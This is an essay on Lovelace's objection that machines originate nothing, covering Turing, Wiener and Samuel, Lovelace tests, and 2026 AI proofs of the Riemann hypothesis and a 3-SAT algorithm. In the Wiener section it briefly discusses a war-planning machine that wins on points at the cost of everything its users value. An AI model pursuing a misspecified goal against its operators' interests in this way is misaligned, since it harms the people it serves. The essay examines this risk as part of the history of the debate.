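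Turing calls the comparison one of his "recitations tending to produce belief" and does not claim that it proves anything. The comparison also needs a way to tell a new idea from mere output. By Lovelace's account, the Engine could compute millions of Bernoulli numbers from a single set of cards. It would not fall quiet like the piano string, but a long run of numbers is hardly what Turing means by a theory.

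Turing thought that a machine would need about a billion binary digits of storage to play the imitation game well. He could write about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people would need fifty years to write that much, even if they discarded nothing. "Some more expeditious method seems desirable," he wrote. He proposed programming something like a child's mind, rather than an adult's, and then educating it. If the first child machine learned badly, the experimenter would change it and try again. Turing compared this process to evolution, with the experimenter's judgment replacing natural selection. He thought it should be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can choose a change likely to fix it.

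Part of the teaching would use rewards and punishments. The machine's makers would build it so that a punishment signal made whatever had just happened less likely to happen again, and a reward signal made it more likely. Turing notes that this assumes no feelings in the machine. He also sees that this method would be very slow, because each signal carries so little information. His example is a child learning the poem "Casabianca" by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess. Even with yes-or-no questions, finding each letter would take about five answers, since four can distinguish only sixteen possibilities.

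Turing therefore wanted a second, "unemotional" channel through which the teacher could give orders in a symbolic language. If the machine has stored as a fact that everything the teacher says is true, and the teacher says, "Do your homework now," the machine can infer that the order is well established. Its makers have built it to carry out any such order. Other orders could govern its reasoning, such as never to use a slower method once a faster one is known. The teacher would supply some of these, but Turing expected the machine to arrive at others by generalizing from experience.

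Turing argues that a machine can learn even though its basic rules stay fixed and must already cover every change it undergoes. Learning alters less important rules, which hold only for a time, and he compares the arrangement to the Constitution of the United States. This is his 1947 answer in more detail, in which the machine always follows its original instructions, and those instructions include how to revise the others.

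Turing then gives his most direct reply to Lovelace's objection. The teacher of a learning machine will often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though still able to predict its behaviour to some extent. In ordinary computing, by contrast, the programmer tries to have a clear picture of the machine's state at every moment. Turing says the view that a machine can do only what we know how to order it to do "appears strange" when applied to one that has been through a long education.

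Abramson (2008), in *Turing's Responses to Two Objections*, argues that this is the real purpose of learning machines in Turing's thought. He connects them with Lovelace's objection, while other readers have connected them with the mathematical objection, which rests on proofs that any given machine must fail to answer some questions correctly. In *Descartes' influence on Turing*, Abramson (2011) takes Turing to mean that a computer thinks only if its behaviour is unpredictable even to someone who has its program.

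Abramson illustrates the last clause with the example of a composer who writes several symphonies, devises an algorithm that reproduces them, and dies without telling anyone how it works. The computer's audience could not predict the music, but nobody who knew the story would say the computer had originated it. A machine that contains only what its maker understood will always fail Abramson's condition. A machine that learns may meet it, though some will fail. *Passed the Turing Test* (2024) similarly concludes that Turing turned to learning because a fully preprogrammed machine, which he thought little better than one with a man hidden inside, is open to Lovelace's objection.

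The 1950 paper only partly supports this. Turing says in it that teachers will often not know what goes on inside the machine, but he doesn't say that a machine must be unpredictable to think. Abramson's clearest evidence comes from talks Turing gave in 1951 and 1952. In the paper, Turing's stated reason for having machines learn is that it would save work. The two motives are compatible, but only Abramson's makes learning an answer to Lovelace.

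An example in *The Spectator* (1951) shows why a machine that learns can still fail Abramson's condition. A deciphering program compares each letter with a key, counts how often each letter occurs, and tries the most common first. It speeds up as it goes, and when given a message in another language, it slows down and then speeds up again as it "learns" the new frequencies. The writer remarks that this might impress an audience "until the secret was explained". The program changes its behaviour through experience, but its programmer foresaw exactly how it would change.

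Turing had nothing in 1950 that clearly did better. He reported that he had taught one child machine "a few things", but by a method "too unorthodox" for the experiment to count as a real success. In his introduction to Turing's paper, Copeland suggests that this was a machine from the 1948 report, one that existed only on paper. Turing had organized it into a universal machine, but admitted that his technique was not much like how anyone would teach a child.

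## Can a machine that only follows orders originate something?

Lovelace's objection can be put as an argument with two premises. The first is that a machine does only what people order it to do. The second is that whoever gives an order is the source of everything that follows from it. The conclusion is that a machine originates nothing. Hardly anyone denies that a working computer follows its program, so the argument depends mostly on the second premise.

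The person who gives an order is not always the only source of the result. A patron who orders a portrait causes the painting to exist, but we say that the painter originated it, because the patron left the pose, the light and the brushwork to the painter. Objecting that painters have judgment and machines have none assumes roughly what the argument was supposed to prove. The person giving the order is the only source if whoever carries it out adds nothing, and we still have to find out whether machines add anything.

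### Orders and their consequences

On 15 May 1951 Turing gave a talk on BBC radio, *Can Digital Computers Think?*, in a series on the new machines. Hartree had opened the series ten days earlier. *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines* (Jones, 2004) quotes him telling listeners that a computer carries out its instructions "literally and blindly". Hartree also quoted Lovelace, but by then he had added "only" to her sentence, making it "can only do what we know how to order it to perform". The next speaker, the Manchester mathematician Max Newman, wanted to treat her remark "with some reserve". He pointed out that even the author of a fairly short program may be unable to predict what it will do.

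Even a two-line rule can show what Newman meant. The rule halves a number if it is even, and triples it and adds 1 if it is odd. Repeating the rule from 26 reaches 1 in ten steps, but from 27 it takes 111 steps and climbs as high as 9,232 along the way.

Turing said that he agreed with Lovelace's statement "as far as it goes". As in his 1947 lecture, he granted that people were using computers only for work they had planned in advance, like a military operation, but thought that they could use them differently. He now also separated two claims that Hartree's wording combines. The first, that a machine can do only what we order it to do, is true because anything else would be a mechanical fault. The second, that a machine can do only what we *know how* to order, does not follow, because we can give an order without knowing what it will bring about. Similarly, a seed we plant grows whether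 or not we understand germination. If a program did something interesting that nobody had anticipated, Turing was "inclined to say that the machine had originated something".

The seed illustrates how someone can start a process without being the source of everything it produces, but it doesn't show that the machine is the source. Nobody planned the 9,232 in the example above, and it would be odd to say that a computer running the rule had originated it. Turing presumably meant the word "interesting" to exclude such cases, but he did not explain it. He did see that unpredictability alone proves little. He wrote that a roulette wheel or a supply of radium could make a machine's behaviour look free but would not solve the main problem of how to program it to think.

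Some philosophers would ask for more than an interesting surprise. Ismayilzada, Paul and colleagues (2024), in *Creativity in AI*, a survey of the field, describe an example from the philosopher Berys Gaut. Movements of the earth's crust produce diamonds, which are valuable and sometimes new in form, but we would hardly call the crust creative. Gaut concludes that creativity needs an agent, something with beliefs or desires, and that the agent must also act intentionally. A person who knocks over some paints and happens to produce a beautiful picture has not been creative either. By this standard, a machine would have to mean to do what it did, and Turing's seed would fail along with the diamonds. (The survey opens with an epigraph, "Computers can't create anything", which it attributes to Lovelace. She never wrote it.)

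In the same broadcast, Turing raised a danger that does not depend on any of this. If machines could think, they might think more intelligently than people, "and then where should we be?" Even if we kept them subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", he said, we would feel greatly humbled as a species. He admitted that pigs or rats might also supersede us one day, but said nobody worried about this because people had lived with them for so long without their becoming much cleverer. He thought the danger from machines was much closer and, if it came at all, would almost certainly come within a thousand years.

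### Wiener against Samuel

Nine years later, this danger led to a dispute in the journal *Science*. It began in May 1960 with *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* by Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Wiener (1960) argued that machines can exceed their designers' limitations, and that this makes them both effective and dangerous. Hong (2004), in *Man and Machine in the 1960s*, notes that Wiener was contrasting these machines with the industrial machines of the Victorian age, when Samuel Butler wrote a novel about machines that dominate people.

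The machines in Wiener's examples are perfectly obedient. One of them plans a war by playing it as a game. If the rules for winning differ from what the country really wants, the machine may find a policy that wins on points "at the cost of every interest we have at heart". Wiener also retold the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, who makes a broom carry water while his master is away and nearly drowns before the master returns. The broom does exactly what the boy told it to do. (The fable was popular with people writing about computers. Burck (1964), in *Will the computer outwit man?*, a feature in *Fortune*, begins with it too.)

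Arthur Samuel, a computer scientist who had written a checkers program that learned to play better than he did, replied that September. In the part of his reply quoted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*, he wrote that a machine "is not a genie" and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He argued that any intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions" that follow from the programmer's by rules the programmer specified. He thought that anyone who disagreed had to believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion and our own actions are just as mechanical.

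Samuel's claim depends on what counts as "put in". He gave his program the rules of checkers and a method for learning. Its good moves followed from these and from the games it played, but he could not have listed them beforehand. If we say that he put them in anyway, because they followed from what he supplied, we must also say that whoever teaches a student the axioms of geometry has put in every theorem the student later proves. Samuel could avoid this only by saying that people have a will and machines do not. Much of the disagreement about machines was therefore about whether people differ from them in this way. In 1951 Turing assumed the opposite, that brains are "a sort of machine". Martin Armstrong, who reviewed Turing's broadcast for *The Listener*, disliked the idea because calling a machine's activity thought seemed to him to define thought as a mechanical process.

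For safety, it hardly matters who was right about this. Even if Samuel was right that all of a machine's intentions come from its programmer, the subsidiary intentions are the dangerous ones, because nobody has examined them. A machine told to win a war on points may derive the aim of sacrificing anything that earns no points. In Samuel's sense that aim belongs to the programmer, but the country still loses what it wanted to protect. Samuel doesn't seem to have changed his mind. Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, praised another of Wiener's papers as "level-headed" for seeing no great harm in computers, and contrasted it with the 1960 article.

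### Tests named after Lovelace

In 2001 Selmer Bringsjord, Paul Bello and David Ferrucci tried to turn the objection into a test, which they called the Lovelace Test. Riedl (2014), in *The Lovelace 2.0 Test of Artificial Creativity and Intelligence*, lists its three conditions: the machine must produce an output, it must do so by processes it can repeat and not through a hardware fluke, and its designer, or somebody with the designer's knowledge and resources, must be unable to explain how it did so.

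Riedl also reports the criticism that no machine could ever pass the test, because anyone able to build the machine could explain its output given enough time. If the machine had learned from data, they could work out which data it needed.

Whether the critics are right depends on what counts as an explanation. If a complete record of the machine's arithmetic is enough, they are right, because the designer of a digital computer can always provide one. If the explanation has to be something a person can follow, the test may be far too easy. The engineers behind a large language model know how they trained it and can inspect every number inside it, but they usually can't say why it produced one sentence and not another. Such a model would pass with a dull sentence as easily as with a brilliant one. On either reading, the test measures how well designers understand their machine, so an output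 could pass this year and fail next year because the designers had learned more.

Riedl's replacement, the Lovelace 2.0 Test, has no condition about explanation. A human evaluator chooses a type of work, such as a story or a painting, and sets requirements for it in ordinary language. Riedl's example is a love story in which aliens kidnap the boy and the girl has to rescue the world with help from a talking cat. The machine passes if the evaluator is satisfied that the result meets the requirements. A referee can veto requirements that would be unrealistic for an average person, and the result need not be better than an unskilled person's work.

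To score a machine, each evaluator starts with one requirement and adds another each round until the machine fails. If three evaluators see it fail in rounds 4, 6 and 8, Riedl's formula gives an average of 6. He calls this the mean number of challenges passed, but that would be 5. Riedl wrote in 2014 that no existing story generator could pass, because most needed a description of the story's world in advance. Language models now write such stories on request.

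This test measures how well a machine meets unusual and complicated requests. That is a kind of following orders, so a high score would not necessarily contradict Lovelace. But the evaluator specifies only the result and leaves the machine to find the steps, which nobody could have done with the Engine.

Gajewska (2025), in *The Lovelace Test of Intelligence*, used people's reactions to pictures instead. Forty-six Polish master's students of cognitive science or computer science rated two AI-generated and two human works from 1 to 5, tried to pick out the AI image in each of five pairs, and judged three more images one at a time. Nearly all the AI images came from DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator. Gajewska took pictures that OpenAI had posted online and looked for human paintings similar in style and content.

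The average rating was 3.3 for the AI images and 3.2 for the human ones, a difference that chance could easily explain. In the pairs, the students identified the AI image 75.2% of the time. With single images they were right 46.4% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. When shown a picture of a melancholy puppy drinking coffee in a diner, in the style of Edward Hopper, 21.7% recognized that DALL-E 2 had made it.

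These figures rest on very few pictures. The pair that students found easiest, with 93.5% correct, set Gustav Klimt's *The Kiss* beside an AI version of it, and many students had probably seen the original. OpenAI had also chosen which images to publish, so the study compares DALL-E 2's better work with human paintings. Even a much larger study of this kind would measure whether people can recognize AI pictures and how much they like them. Neither is the same as origination, since a perfect forgery of a little-known painting would do very well on both measures.

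### The Riemann hypothesis and 3-SAT

Mathematics gives better evidence, because people can check whether a proof is correct and whether it is new. The Riemann hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain the language and its mathematical library, certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They used two separate tools to confirm that it proves exactly the Riemann hypothesis, and ran it through several independent proof checkers.

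*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an announcement in which Alpöge describes how he and Claude divided the work. Alpöge wanted to combine two quite different ideas from a simpler "toy setting", and he guided Claude to the corresponding situation in the real problem. After that, he writes, "Claude began to leave me in awe". He singles out one suggestion about a chain of constructions called theta lifts. For a weighted count of the primes up to *X*, Claude suggested a chain of length √*X*, or a thousand lifts when *X* is a million.

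Nobody knew these steps in advance or knows all of them now. Pagel (2026) points out in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* that no human has read the 17 million lines, and that a readable version would run to more than 250,000 pages. If the order was "prove the Riemann hypothesis", Claude did something nobody knew how to order in Lovelace's sense, because nobody could have spelled out the procedure.

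A defender of the objection can reply that the real orders were the programs that trained and ran the model. The computers did follow those programs exactly, but the engineers who wrote them had no proof of the Riemann hypothesis to put in, and could not have found one by reading their own code. For the objection to hold, a single set of orders must be strictly obeyed by the machine and also contain the ideas in the result. The engineers' programs meet only the first condition. Alpöge's guidance contained some of the ideas, but by his account many of the others came from Claude.

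The proof is another case in which the danger from AI depends little on who deserves the credit. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the risks of AI, who says that a week before the proof, forecasters still expected one in about 2035. Yudkowsky fears that the same methods will make AI very good at anything people can test, including building better AI. He would have the same reason to worry if Alpöge deserved all the credit.

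Alpöge is an expert who contributed ideas of his own, so the Riemann proof is not the clearest test of what a machine can do alone. In August 2026 Anthropic had described an earlier attempt on the hypothesis in which Jarred Sumner, who was not a mathematician, gave the orders. Sumner asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at it. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. When Sumner told it to try again, it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself, which ran thousands of numerical checks and reviewed one another's work. It did not prove the hypothesis, but it found a new lower bound. Sumner's messages during this time were mostly encouragement, such as "keep going" and "believe in yourself", so it is hard to see how he could be the source of the mathematics.

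Another result involved even less help. A 3-SAT problem is a list of conditions such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true", and the task is to find out whether the variables can be set to true or false so that every condition holds. There are 2ⁿ ways to set *n* variables, which is more than a billion for 30 variables and doubles with each one added. Methods cleverer than trying every choice already existed, but they also took exponential time. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) explains that the hypothesis was the claim that the worst cases will always take exponential time.

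Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes this with an algorithm whose running time is 2 to a power that grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of *n*, the number of variables. If that power were √*n*, for example, it would rise only from 10 to 20 as the number of variables rose from 100 to 400. The algorithm also counts the choices that satisfy the conditions. Anthropic reports that an internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm on 16 October 2026 with "no human input", and that researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation. The paper's web page lists human understanding of it as "some parts".

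People trained the model and presumably gave it the problem, so "no human input" most naturally means only that nobody supplied ideas while it worked. In that case, the person who gave the order contributed the question and the model contributed the answer, much like the patron and the painter.

A sceptic could still say that the model only recombined what mathematicians had already written. Ismayilzada and colleagues raise a similar doubt about language models in general, whose impressive output might come from memorizing training data or interpolating between examples. Memorization cannot explain a proof or an algorithm that nobody had written down. Recombination may well be part of the explanation, but Alpöge describes his own contribution to the Riemann proof as combining two ideas, and nobody would call it unoriginal for that reason. Anthropic mentions that a model at OpenAI independently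 reached a similar result on 3-SAT at about the same time. This might suggest that the existing literature was already close to the answer, but Newton and Leibniz also discovered calculus independently, and we credit them both.

### Should the credit go to people anyway?

In *Evaluating mathematical merit* (2026), Guo, a mathematician at Renmin University of China, proposes a rule for judging papers as human research. Guo would subtract everything that standard AI tools can reproduce, even if a person did it by hand, and credit indispensable human input, such as choosing the problem, making a decisive observation, creating concepts, and taking responsibility for the result. Guo compares AI to high-speed rail, which carries travellers a long way but does not choose where they go.

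This is a reasonable way to decide which mathematician to hire, but we can't use it to determine whether a machine originated anything, because it excludes the machine's part from the start. If we apply it to the 3-SAT paper, we keep the choice of problem, the presentation and the responsibility, which all have value, but we subtract the algorithm, which contained the new idea.

Guo's rule also gives odd results over time. Suppose a mathematician invents a method by hand, and a year later standard tools can reproduce it. The rule would then subtract the method, although the mathematician still invented it. So the rule measures how hard a contribution is to replace.

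Guo's argument is stronger about the choice of problem. Riemann posed his hypothesis in 1859, and people also formulated the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Both were questions that mathematicians already considered important when Claude worked on them. Guo argues that creating a new framework or field may be worth more than solving a problem someone else posed. The 2026 results are good evidence that a machine can originate a proof or an algorithm, but they do not show that it can come up with a worthwhile question.
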